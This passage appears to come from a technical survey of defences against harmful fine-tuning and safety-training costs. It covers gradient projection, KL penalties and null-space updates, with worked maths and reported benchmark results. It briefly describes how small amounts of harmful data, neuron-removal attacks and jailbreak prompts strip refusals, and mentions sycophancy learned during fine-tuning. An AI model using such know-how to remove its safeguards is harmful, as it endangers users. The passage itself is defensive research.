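$$\nabla \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = -\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\nabla q_i.$$

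At the start, every ratio $p_i/q_i$ is 1, so the gradient is $-\nabla \sum_i q_i$. This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Unlike the KL loss, the refusal loss has a nonzero slope even before fine-tuning changes the model. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and one adjustable number $z$ sets its probability of refusing to $q = \sigma(z)$. If the original model refused with probability 0.9, the slope with respect to $z$ is $q - 0.9$ for the KL loss and $q - 1$ for the refusal loss. Before fine-tuning, these slopes are 0 and −0.1. If fine-tuning lowers the probability to 0.8, they become −0.1 and −0.2. The KL loss pulls the model back only to 0.9, while the refusal loss keeps pushing it toward 1. A KL loss can therefore preserve the original model's behavior but cannot add refusals that were already missing.

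On SafeGrad's first step with the KL loss, the inner product is zero, so the sign test detects no conflict and SafeGrad applies the ordinary task update. Projection can take effect only after the model has drifted.

Conflict can then arise almost automatically. For a small drift $d = \theta - \theta_0$, the KL loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions on the safety data are to each combination of weights. The gradient of this loss is $Fd$. After one plain step, $d = -\eta g_{\text{task}}$, so the safety gradient is about $-\eta F g_{\text{task}}$. If the next task gradient is the same, their inner product is

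$$-\eta\, g_{\text{task}}^\top F g_{\text{task}},$$

which is never positive, because $F$ has no negative eigenvalues. It is strictly negative whenever the task step changes the predictions on the safety data to first order, even if the customer's data are harmless. Real task gradients vary from batch to batch, so the sign will not always follow this rule. But a negative inner product with a KL gradient is weak evidence of harmful data, since it may only mean that training is still moving the model in the direction in which it has already drifted.

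The same calculation suggests that projection should have some benefit, especially early in training. The drift is still small then, so the KL gradient is short, and adding $\rho$ times that gradient changes the update very little. Projection removes the whole opposing component however short the safety gradient is, because the formula divides by that gradient's squared length. However, the direction of a very short gradient estimated from a few examples may be noisy, and Yi and colleagues did not compare the early steps with and without projection.

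### KL training without projection

Yi and colleagues did not test the KL loss without projection, so it is unclear from their results how much of the defense comes from the KL loss alone. The closest comparison is in *Selective Generalization*, where Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of limiting unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. They tested a KL penalty and gradient projection separately but did not combine them.

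In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A KL penalty and DPO gave better trade-offs than gradient projection between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere. Mixing the good examples into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight improved general alignment but made the model learn the medical task less well.

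In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which every answer the user proposed was correct. The model got better at arithmetic but also started agreeing with users who were wrong. Projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and resistance to this sycophancy, though the 95% confidence intervals over six training runs were wide. They plotted a curve for methods with an adjustable penalty but only one point for projection, which had no obvious setting to vary.

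The two experiments make it plausible that a KL penalty alone would account for a good part of SafeGrad's protection, but they don't settle the question because neither measured refusals after harmful fine-tuning. Running SafeGrad with the sign test switched off, at several values of $\rho$, would show how much of the protection comes from projection.

### SafeGrad in another team's experiments

Another group, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), tested SafeGrad as a baseline for their own method in *SPARD* and got weaker results. They fine-tuned two models on GSM8K, added harmful examples equal to 10% of the mathematics data, and averaged the results over four sets of harmful examples, used one at a time. Their attack success rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated above 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Each cell below shows that rate, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

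| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.0 / 77.7 | 30.6 / 62.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9 / 86.8 | 91.4 / 72.3 |
| SafeInstr | 73.6 / 86.3 | 82.0 / 72.2 |
| Lisa | 19.1 / 78.5 | 24.2 / 65.0 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 / 85.7 | 71.8 / 64.3 |
| SPARD | 9.5 / 85.8 | 12.1 / 71.2 |

On Qwen, SafeGrad prevented about five-sixths of the rise in attack success and kept most of the gain in mathematics. Lisa left the model safer than SafeGrad did, but with hardly any new mathematical ability. On LLaMA, SafeGrad prevented only about a third of the rise in attack success and raised accuracy only two points above the original model's, compared with ten for plain fine-tuning.

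The LLaMA average combines very different results. SafeGrad's attack success rate was 50.8% when the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, and 98.4% when they came from a set of instructions rewritten as questions. Yi and colleagues drew both their harmful and safety examples from an extended version of BeaverTails. A close match between the two may have made the safety gradient an unusually good guide to what to remove. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high, and larger steps make the first-order reasoning behind projection less accurate. The cause of the LLaMA failure remains unclear because they did not vary these factors one at a time, and because teams often tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

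SafeGrad did better in some other tests. When all the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned, it lowered attack success from 74.0% to 23.2%, while accuracy fell from 51.5% to 50.4%. On science questions with Qwen, it lowered attack success from 40.3% to 20.6%, close to the original model's 19.0%. Fine-tuning Qwen on GSM8K took 54% longer with SafeGrad.

SPARD's own update rule is closely related to projection but reacts to the level of the safety loss. It takes an ordinary task step to a new point $\theta^+$ and measures the safety loss there. If the loss exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it then makes the correction

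$$\theta \leftarrow \theta^+ - \frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+) - \tau}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}},$$

with an upper limit on the fraction. In the two-weight example, the task step raises the safety loss by $\eta$. If the loss started exactly at $\tau$, SPARD subtracts $\eta$ from the second weight and cancels its increase. The result is the same as a step along the projected gradient (2, 0).

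The two rules behave differently when errors build up. SafeGrad's projection responds only to conflict in the current step, so its weighted safety term must repair earlier damage. SPARD keeps correcting as long as the measured loss is above the threshold, whatever the sign of the current inner product. Part of SPARD's advantage comes from choosing safety examples that are varied and similar to the training data. With randomly chosen safety examples, its average attack success rate on Qwen was 15.9%, still about half of SafeGrad's.

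### Correcting either gradient at random

NeuronGuard, by Gao and colleagues, uses the same sign test but picks at random which gradient to correct. When the task and safety gradients conflict, it removes the component of the chosen gradient that opposes the other, then adds the two together. The random choice is meant to avoid favoring one objective across many steps.

The random choice makes a substantial difference to individual steps. In the two-weight example, correcting the task gradient gives a final gradient of (2, 1), as in SafeGrad. Correcting the safety gradient turns (0, 1) into (0.4, 0.8), and adding the task gradient gives (2.4, −0.2). These are the effects of one step:

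| Gradient corrected | Final gradient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | (2, 1) | $-3\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| Safety | (2.4, −0.2) | $-5\eta$ | $+0.2\eta$ |
| Average of the two | (2.2, 0.4) | $-4\eta$ | $-0.4\eta$ |

When NeuronGuard corrects the safety gradient, it leaves the harmful component in the task gradient, so a large task gradient can still raise the safety loss. Individual steps can therefore be exceptions to Gao and colleagues' claim that both objectives always progress in directions that do not oppose each other, though both losses fall on average in this example.

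NeuronGuard's safety loss is also more demanding than SafeGrad's. At regular intervals, simple classifiers identify the neurons in each layer that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The method then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both normally and with those neurons switched off. A KL term keeps the outputs in these two conditions similar, but it does not anchor the model to its original behavior because it compares two versions of the current model. The training is meant to spread refusal over more neurons, so that an attacker cannot disable it by removing a few.

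After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2, Gao and colleagues attacked it with five methods for writing prompts that get around refusals. These succeeded 15% to 35% of the time without a defense and at most 1% with NeuronGuard. An attack that removes safety neurons succeeded 89% of the time without the defense and 4% with it. NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on SST2 from 93% to 92%, but the drop was sometimes larger. On GSM8K, it lowered Qwen's accuracy from 65% to 58%.

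These figures mostly reflect the method as a whole, although Gao and colleagues also tested a version without projection. They report that removing any component either raised attack success or lowered accuracy. They also found that identifying the safety neurons only once, instead of updating the list during training, raised the success rate of the neuron-removal attack from 4% to 29%. Extra refusal training with the neurons switched off directly defends against that attack, while projection has no specific connection to it.

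### Removing conflict with several safety directions

SafeGrad compares the task gradient with a single vector, the whole safety gradient. Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), the method in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead uses a small set of safety directions. Zhang and colleagues estimate the dominant direction from a single safety example and remove the components of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace.

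A simple version of such a rule shows why the difference could matter. Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be perpendicular safety directions of length 1, each with a positive inner product with the safety gradient. For every direction that the task gradient opposes, subtract the opposing part:

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \sum_{i:\,\langle g_{\text{task}}, s_i\rangle < 0} \langle g_{\text{task}}, s_i\rangle\, s_i.$$

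For example, a model with three weights might have a safety gradient of (0, 2, 1) and a task gradient of (2, 1, −1). Their inner product is +1, so SafeGrad leaves the task gradient unchanged. But if the safety directions are the second and third weights, the task gradient opposes the safety gradient on the third. The rule above changes the task gradient to (2, 1, 0), which doubles the fall in the safety loss from $\eta$ to $2\eta$ and reduces the fall in the task loss from $6\eta$ to $5\eta$. If different directions matter for different kinds of harmful request, checking them separately prevents improved safety on one kind from hiding reduced safety on another.

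Zhang and colleagues report that SPF maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the training data are adversarial. They also report that SPF remains effective under long fine-tuning and against jailbreaks that adapt to the model. From their theoretical analysis, they conclude that training on the task still converges and that the loss of safety is bounded.

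Estimating the direction from one example seems optimistic, given that SafeGrad with the refusal loss still had a harmful score of 31.5% when it used ten safety examples. Both findings can hold if a few directions remain useful throughout training but the gradient from a small refusal set does not. As the model learns those refusals, their loss and gradient shrink, even if it has begun to comply with other harmful requests. A stored direction does not shrink, but it may become outdated as the weights change.

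### Limiting the total change in the weights

Other defenses limit how far and in which directions the weights move over the whole of fine-tuning. Safe LoRA (2024) subtracts the weights of a base model from those of the aligned chat model built on it, which gives a matrix for each layer representing what alignment training changed. After fine-tuning, Safe LoRA compares each layer's LoRA update with its projection onto the space defined by this matrix. Where the two differ too much, it replaces the update with the projection. The method needs no safety data and no further training.

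AsFT applies the same reference during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compute $d = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$ once, before fine-tuning, and add a penalty on the part of the weight change $\Delta W$ that is orthogonal to it:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \|(I - C)\Delta W\|^2, \qquad C = d(d^\top d)^{-1}d^\top.$$

Yang and colleagues penalize movement orthogonal to $d$ because they found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost at right angles to it. SafeGrad leaves the orthogonal part of the task gradient alone, but its reference direction is the safety gradient, which describes how the safety loss responds at the current weights. The direction $d$ is instead the total result of alignment training, which usually teaches a model much more than refusals.

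The AsFT experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 examples of the news task, with ratios of harmful data from 0% to 20%. The harmful score, the percentage of answers that a classifier judges unsafe, averaged 4.1% with AsFT, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 21.5% with plain fine-tuning. Average task accuracy was 83.8%, 81.0% and 83.3%, in the same order. The gaps in harmful score were wider on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, where AsFT scored 14.4%, Safe LoRA 36.0% and plain fine-tuning 56.0%. AsFT also had the lowest average harmful score across four models from three families.

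The evidence that the alignment direction itself is responsible is weaker. Yang and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.0006 between $d$ and harmful updates, and about 0.008 between $d$ and random directions. They treat the lower figure as a sign that harmful updates are especially orthogonal. Yet over 99.99% of the squared length lies outside $d$ in both cases. If $d$ acts as a single direction, the penalty therefore falls on almost any movement of the weights, harmful or not. (The formula can also behave quite differently when applied to each matrix separately. For a square matrix $d$ of full rank, $C$ is the identity and the penalty disappears.)

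An ablation has the same ambiguity. Penalizing movement along $d$, instead of movement orthogonal to it, did not lower the harmful score, but we would expect this if updates contain almost no movement along $d$. A better control would penalize the total distance from the original weights, with no reference direction. If it worked as well as AsFT, the benefit would come from staying close to the original model.

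Yang and colleagues also measured how far they could move the weights in each direction before safety failed. In Llama-2, they could move the weights 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction taken from harmful fine-tuning, and the ratio was larger still in Qwen-2 and Gemma-2. These results show that the harmful direction is dangerous, but not that every direction orthogonal to $d$ is. Random directions are also almost entirely orthogonal to $d$, and earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes.

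A version of AsFT for cases where the base model is unavailable uses harmful data to estimate a harmful direction, then steers training into that direction's orthogonal complement. Averaged over five dataset sizes with 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning and 3.2% for standard AsFT, which uses a broad penalty instead of steering away from one estimated direction.

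Safe LoRA also did poorly in both of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that the difference between a chat model and its base model is a good guide to refusals but a bad guide to flattery, which alignment training may increase. So the reference direction may protect only the behaviors that the original alignment training improved.

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), starts from the layers' responses to harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, it splits the pretrained weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant parts, using a singular value decomposition that accounts for how the layer's inputs vary. It also restricts the weight changes to a null space, the set of changes that have no effect on chosen inputs.

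The null-space idea is easiest to see in one layer. If the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, then changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ changes the output by $\Delta W x$. Suppose the inputs from harmful prompts all lie along (1, 0). Any $\Delta W$ whose first column is zero leaves the layer's response to them unchanged but can still alter its response to inputs along (0, 1). Unlike SafeGrad's guarantee, this holds for changes of any size. If the change to every trained layer maps that layer's inputs from harmful prompts to exactly zero, the whole network gives the same outputs as before on those prompts.

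The guarantee covers only inputs within the protected space. Protecting a wider variety of harmful prompts leaves fewer directions for learning the task, and if their inputs span the whole space, no change is possible. A practical method has to ignore some weaker directions, so its protection is only approximate. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-Chat, GuardSpace had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% for AsFT.

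### Tests on harmless training data

Most of this evidence comes from datasets with openly harmful examples, although harmless data can also weaken refusals. Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad's defense only on datasets with at least 5% harmful examples. On harmless data, the average cosine they measured between the task and safety gradients was slightly positive, so the sign test might rarely trigger projection. Any protection would then come mainly from the added safety gradient. With a KL loss, however, the drift itself could trigger projection.

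Yang and colleagues did include a run without harmful data, in which the harmful score was 1.6% with AsFT and 2.4% with both Safe LoRA and plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning on the news task did so little damage that it is hard to tell from this run whether a defense works.

Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard on four fine-tuning tasks, all harmless. They compared models fine-tuned with and without the defense but gave no attack success rates for the original models, so some of the attacks may have worked just as well before fine-tuning. Their results show that NeuronGuard makes a model harder to attack, but not how much of that benefit comes from preventing damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

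Alpaca would be a harder test, since it weakened refusals every time Cao and colleagues used it to fine-tune their main models with LoRA. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, with the same safety batches and the same $\rho$ in every run, would show whether projection adds anything when the training data contain nothing openly harmful.

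## Removing the part of a safety update that harms capability

Projection can also protect a model's general ability during safety training. SafeGrad and similar defenses correct the task gradient to preserve refusals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun and colleagues, introduces orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which corrects the safety gradient instead. The paper treats safety training as one stage in a sequence, where each stage can make the model forget what it learned before.

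### How OGPSA works

The developer chooses a few small datasets, each representing an ability the model should keep. For helpfulness, Sun and colleagues used 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with rated answers. For truthfulness, they used 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each dataset. These are the reference gradients $r_1, \dots, r_M$.
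2. Turn them into perpendicular directions of length 1 with the Gram–Schmidt process. The first direction, $u_1$, is $r_1$ divided by its length. From each later reference gradient, subtract its components along the directions already found and divide the remainder by its length. If almost nothing remains, drop that gradient.
3. At each training step, subtract from the safety gradient its component along every one of these directions:

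$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_j \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_j \rangle\, u_j.$$

4. Update the weights with $\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$.
5. Every $K$ steps, compute new reference gradients and new directions.

Sun and colleagues set $K$ to 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO. They trained on 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, so three passes of SFT take about 234 steps and one pass of DPO takes about 78. So they would compute roughly 8 sets of directions for SFT and 16 for DPO.

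The projected gradient is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so to first order the step leaves all the reference losses where they were.

Of all the directions perpendicular to the reference gradients, the one directly against the projected gradient $\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$ reduces the safety loss fastest. The safety gradient is the sum of $\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$ and a part in the span of the reference gradients. Any allowed direction $v$ is perpendicular to the second part, so $\langle g_{\text{safe}}, v \rangle = \langle \tilde g_{\text{safe}}, v \rangle$. For a $v$ of fixed length, this is most negative when $v$ points directly against $\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$. Sun and colleagues describe the result as local. It applies to small steps and the chosen reference losses, and does not guarantee benchmark scores.

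### Projection without a sign test

Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA does not check whether the gradients conflict, so it also removes parts of the safety update that would have improved general ability.

Suppose a model has three weights, reference gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a safety gradient of (−1, 2, 3). Gram–Schmidt gives the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so OGPSA leaves only the third weight to train. The table compares this with a rule for finding the closest update that raises neither reference loss.

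| Rule | Gradient used | Change in safety loss | Change in first reference loss | Change in second reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (−1, 2, 3) | $-14\eta$ | $+\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| OGPSA | (0, 0, 3) | $-9\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only harm | (0, 2, 3) | $-13\eta$ | 0 | $-2\eta$ |

The last rule does better than OGPSA on both safety and the second reference loss. This is consistent with the steepest-descent result, which considers only directions that hold the reference losses exactly constant. Gradient episodic memory, a 2017 method for training on a sequence of tasks, uses the more permissive kind of constraint.

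The more the safety gradient overlaps with the reference gradients, the more of it the projection removes. With only two directions removed, the loss could be small. For example, if the cosine between the safety gradient and the plane they span is 0.3, projection shortens the gradient by about 5%. Sun and colleagues leave diagnostics of gradient conflict to future work, so their results do not show how often OGPSA removes a harmful part of the update and how often a useful one.

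### What OGPSA preserves

The experiments used safety prompts from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. In the table, StrongReject measures, out of 100, how well the model resists harmful requests rewritten by two jailbreak methods, and WildChat is the percentage of toxic conversations in which the model refuses. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. One rival method mixes in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples ("general data"), and the other averages the weights of the original and trained models ("merging").

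| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.33 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.53 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| with general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.49 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| with merging | 73.4 | 50.0 | 1.62 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| with OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.03 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
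| DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 0.25 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| with general data | 57.3 | 15.4 | 2.59 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| with merging | 73.2 | 30.8 | 1.27 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| with OGPSA | 85.9 | 38.4 | 3.05 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

On Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions and answer factual questions, while safety scores stayed about the same. But MMLU scores were slightly lower with projection than without it.

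On Llama, projection with OGPSA reduced safety somewhat. After DPO, it recovered most of the lost IFEval score, but StrongReject fell by 12 points. Merging gave about the same IFEval score and was 13 points worse on StrongReject, so OGPSA had the better trade-off. When Llama went through SFT and then DPO, OGPSA recovered only 60% of the IFEval loss, and refusals on WildChat dropped from 59.4% to 45.8%.

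Sun and colleagues report no error bars, but the size of the tests gives a rough idea of the noise. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so Qwen's main scores correspond to about 144 correct answers originally, 23 after safety training and 131 with OGPSA. The drop and the recovery are far too large to be chance. IFEval has 541 prompts and a standard error of about two points, so Qwen's recovery on that test also exceeds the noise. Many of the smaller differences in the ablations do not.

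The headline summary is harder to trust. It averages the percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks, and on Qwen it rises from 34.0% to 42.7% with OGPSA. SimpleQA alone contributes 7.5 of those 8.8 points, because the original score is so low that 108 more correct answers count as a very large percentage change. On Llama, the summary rises by 13.2 points, but SimpleQA contributes 15.8, so the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse. The paper recommends relying on the individual scores. None of the ten benchmarks directly tests whether the model refuses harmless requests, since the XSTest score uses only the harmful prompts.

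In one result that does not fit the theory, projection made Qwen safer when the model was trained with DPO alone. Its StrongReject score rose from 63.6 to 72.6, and the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell from 54% to 24%. To first order, a projected step cannot lower the safety loss faster than a full step, so the gain must have come from something other than faster optimization of the safety loss. Perhaps the removed component helped the model fit the training pairs without helping it resist jailbreaks.

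### Choosing and refreshing the reference directions

Under DPO on Qwen, a single direction from the helpfulness data gave a SimpleQA score of 1.94, slightly better than the 1.57 without projection. A direction from the truthfulness data gave 3.17. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference data should match the abilities being preserved, and that two separate directions work better than one. With SFT, though, the truthfulness direction alone gave 3.70 on SimpleQA and 62.9 on IFEval, compared with 3.61 and 63.0 for both directions.

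Another of their experiments casts doubt on the matching explanation. They replaced both reference sets with 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and repeated the SFT run. The SimpleQA score was 3.44, compared with 0.79 without projection, even though the problems contain no factual trivia. The StrongReject safety score was also slightly higher, at 91.2 compared with 90.5.

Safety training may have made the model decline more factual questions, and any data with direct answers may supply a gradient direction that opposes this change. The helpfulness data would then be an exception, since it protected SimpleQA poorly. Whatever the reason, the reference gradients seem to protect something broader than the skill they are meant to represent.

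The method needed very little reference data. With 50 examples per direction, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 3.37, about the same as with 200. The number of examples mattered much less than how often the directions were refreshed.

| Refresh during DPO on Qwen | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 |
| Never refreshed | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 |
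| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 |

Computing the directions once, before training, protected SimpleQA no better than doing nothing, even though the run lasted only about 78 steps with a small learning rate. The pattern was the same with SFT, where SimpleQA was 1.02 with fixed directions and 3.61 when they were refreshed every 30 steps. The relevant gradients evidently change soon after training starts. IFEval scores provide little evidence here because DPO barely lowered them on Qwen.

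### Replaying general data

An alternative to projection is replay, which mixes general examples into the safety data to preserve the model's other skills. Replay looks like a poor choice in the experiments above. On Llama, DPO with replay left the StrongReject score within a point of the original model's, so the safety training had almost no effect.

But this was a weak version of replay. The general examples were much longer than the refusals. Adding them raised the SFT run's input tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so safety data made up only about 16% of the text. If the loss was averaged over tokens, as is common, the refusals had roughly a sixth of the weight. Sun and colleagues tried only one mixture. A smaller share of general data would presumably have kept more of the safety gains.

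The replayed UltraFeedback answers were also a problem, because other models wrote them and learning to imitate them can make a model worse. After SFT, Qwen scored lower with replay than with safety data alone, at 53.4 versus 57.3 on IFEval and 23.6 versus 34.2 on the science questions of GPQA. This partly justifies OGPSA's lack of a sign test, since a lower loss on UltraFeedback doesn't necessarily mean the model is more capable.

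Replay works better when the original model writes the replayed answers, at least in a related setting. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small chat models on new facts and measured forgetting as the average drop on five general benchmarks. The models lost 28.1 points without replay and 7.5 points when training replayed a dataset's own answers to 9,600 general instructions. Replaying the original model's answers to the same instructions reduced the loss to 3.1 points. Also training the model to match the original's full probabilities for each next token reduced it to 2.4 points.

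In Shi and colleagues' experiments, training on short factual answers cut the median response to an IFEval prompt from 190 words to 20, and scores collapsed on tests that require a written answer. MMLU scores, which they computed from the probabilities of the answer options, barely changed. Safety training on refusals had a similar but milder effect in the OGPSA experiments, lowering Qwen's IFEval score by 12 points and its MMLU score by one. Some of the alignment tax may therefore be a change in how the model responds, which replaying its own answers would directly counteract. However, Shi and colleagues did not test safety training, and replay does not always help. In *CapTrack* (2026), adding general data to legal training had mixed effects on forgetting, depending on the model, the ability and the training algorithm.

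Replay's other drawback is its longer training time. On Qwen, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and replay took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Null-space updates in reinforcement learning

OGPSA takes its protected directions from gradients. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a reinforcement learning method that instead takes them from activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. NSPO keeps the model's responses to general prompts fixed. GuardSpace used the same idea for responses to harmful prompts.

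For each weight matrix $W$, Niu and colleagues run the original model on general data and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$, one per token. A weight change $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$ does not change the layer's outputs on that data, because $(W + \Delta)K = WK$. To produce such a change, NSPO multiplies each gradient $G$ by a matrix $P$ that projects onto the directions orthogonal to those inputs. This means $PK = 0$, so $(GP)K = 0$.

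Suppose every general input is a multiple of (3, 4), and one row of the gradient is (2, 1). Projection turns this row into (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with (3, 4) is zero. Steps along the projected row do not change the outputs for general inputs, but they can still change the response to a harmful prompt whose input is (1, 0). That response changes by 0.8 per unit of step size, compared with 2 without projection, so protecting capability slows the safety training.

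Because this protection, like GuardSpace's, holds for changes of any size, Niu and colleagues compute the projection only once, before training.

In practice, no direction is completely unused. Niu and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$, where each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the total squared size of the general inputs along direction $u_i$. They treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.0005. For a change confined to the free directions,

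$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i \|\Delta u_i\|^2 \le 0.0005\,\|\Delta\|^2,$$

so the outputs on the sampled data can move very little.

Niu and colleagues also prove that the projected gradient never points against the safety objective. Its inner product with the original gradient equals its own squared length, which cannot be negative. But it can be zero, so the theorem does not guarantee progress on safety.

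### How well NSPO works

The safety training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, a classifier (Llama-Guard-4-12B) scores their safety, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Niu and colleagues built the projection from 1,000 general examples covering common sense, mathematics and code, and trained on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared NSPO with eight other methods, and the table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and ALERT columns show attack success rates in percent, and the last two columns show accuracy in mathematics.

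| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8 | 41.9 | 8.6 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| DPO on safety labels | 18.3 | 40.9 | 9.6 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 5.8 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 0.8 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

BFPO, which trains on a mixture of general and safety data, preserved the model's mathematical ability but made it only a little safer. W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers, halved the model's score on MATH. NSPO matched or beat W-DOOR on two of the three safety tests with no loss in mathematical ability. On Llama-3-8B, NSPO reduced the HarmBench score from 7.5% to 0.2% and the SORRY-Bench score from 34.2% to 16.8%. The largest capability loss on that model was about three points on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following.

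An ablation compares NSPO's projection with the KL penalty that GRPO normally includes. Without either, the model became much safer but lost a good deal of general ability. The KL penalty prevented that loss but also undid much of the safety gain, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the penalty pulling the model back toward its original, less safe behavior. The projection preserved both general ability and the safety gain.

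A KL penalty computed on the safety prompts, as in standard GRPO, pulls against refusals, but one computed on general prompts would not do so in the same way. Shi and colleagues found 20.6 points of forgetting when they applied the penalty to the new training data and 2.4 when they applied it to general instructions. The strength of the penalty also matters, but Niu and colleagues give it as 0.1 in their description of the experiments and 0.001 in their list of settings. Their ablation shows that projection beat one particular KL penalty, which may not have been a strong one.

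NSPO also has settings that trade safety against general ability. Computing the projection from 2,000 general examples instead of 500 improved general ability but made the model less safe, because more examples leave fewer directions free for the safety update. Raising the eigenvalue threshold had the opposite effect.

### NSPO in another team's experiments

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker results when it tested NSPO as a baseline on the same seven safety benchmarks. The average attack success rate went from 4.59% to 4.68% on Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 3.75% on Llama-3-8B. In the original experiments, it had fallen from 10.7% to 3.2% and from 7.7% to 3.1%, respectively. NSPO did help on Qwen3-4B in the later tests, where the average fell from 2.87% to 1.18%. General ability hardly changed on any model.

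Part of the disagreement is over the original models' scores. On SORRY-Bench, both teams used the benchmark's own scoring model and got almost the same result for Qwen2.5-7B after NSPO, 19.5% and 19.6%. But before training, Li and colleagues measured 19.3%, while Niu and colleagues had measured 41.9%. Differences in prompt format or sampling could explain this gap. If so, much of the apparent improvement on SORRY-Bench depends on how each team tested the original model.

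On HarmBench, by contrast, the teams disagree about the trained model. It scored 0.5% in the original experiments and 5.0% in the later ones, where the score was the same before training. The later experiments used Llama-Guard-4-12B as the judge. This classifier also supplies NSPO's rewards, so a successful run should have scored especially well. The later model became no safer and no less capable, as one would expect if the projection removed nearly all of each update, although a poorly tuned run could give the same result.

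Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, SafeSteer, which restricts the training signal to 50 tokens associated with refusing and does not use projection. SafeSteer lowered the average rate on Qwen2.5-7B to 1.48% without reducing average ability, but lowered it only to 3.54% on Llama-3-8B.

### Training on the model's own answers

Some of the alignment tax may come from the source of the training text. In most safety training, as in the OGPSA experiments, the model imitates refusals it did not write. Fu, Yu and colleagues argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) that even refusals the model wrote earlier are a poor match, because training on a fixed set of texts spreads the correction over whole answers. They found that a safety prompt changes the model's predictions mostly within the first 10 tokens of an answer, where the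 model begins to comply or refuse.

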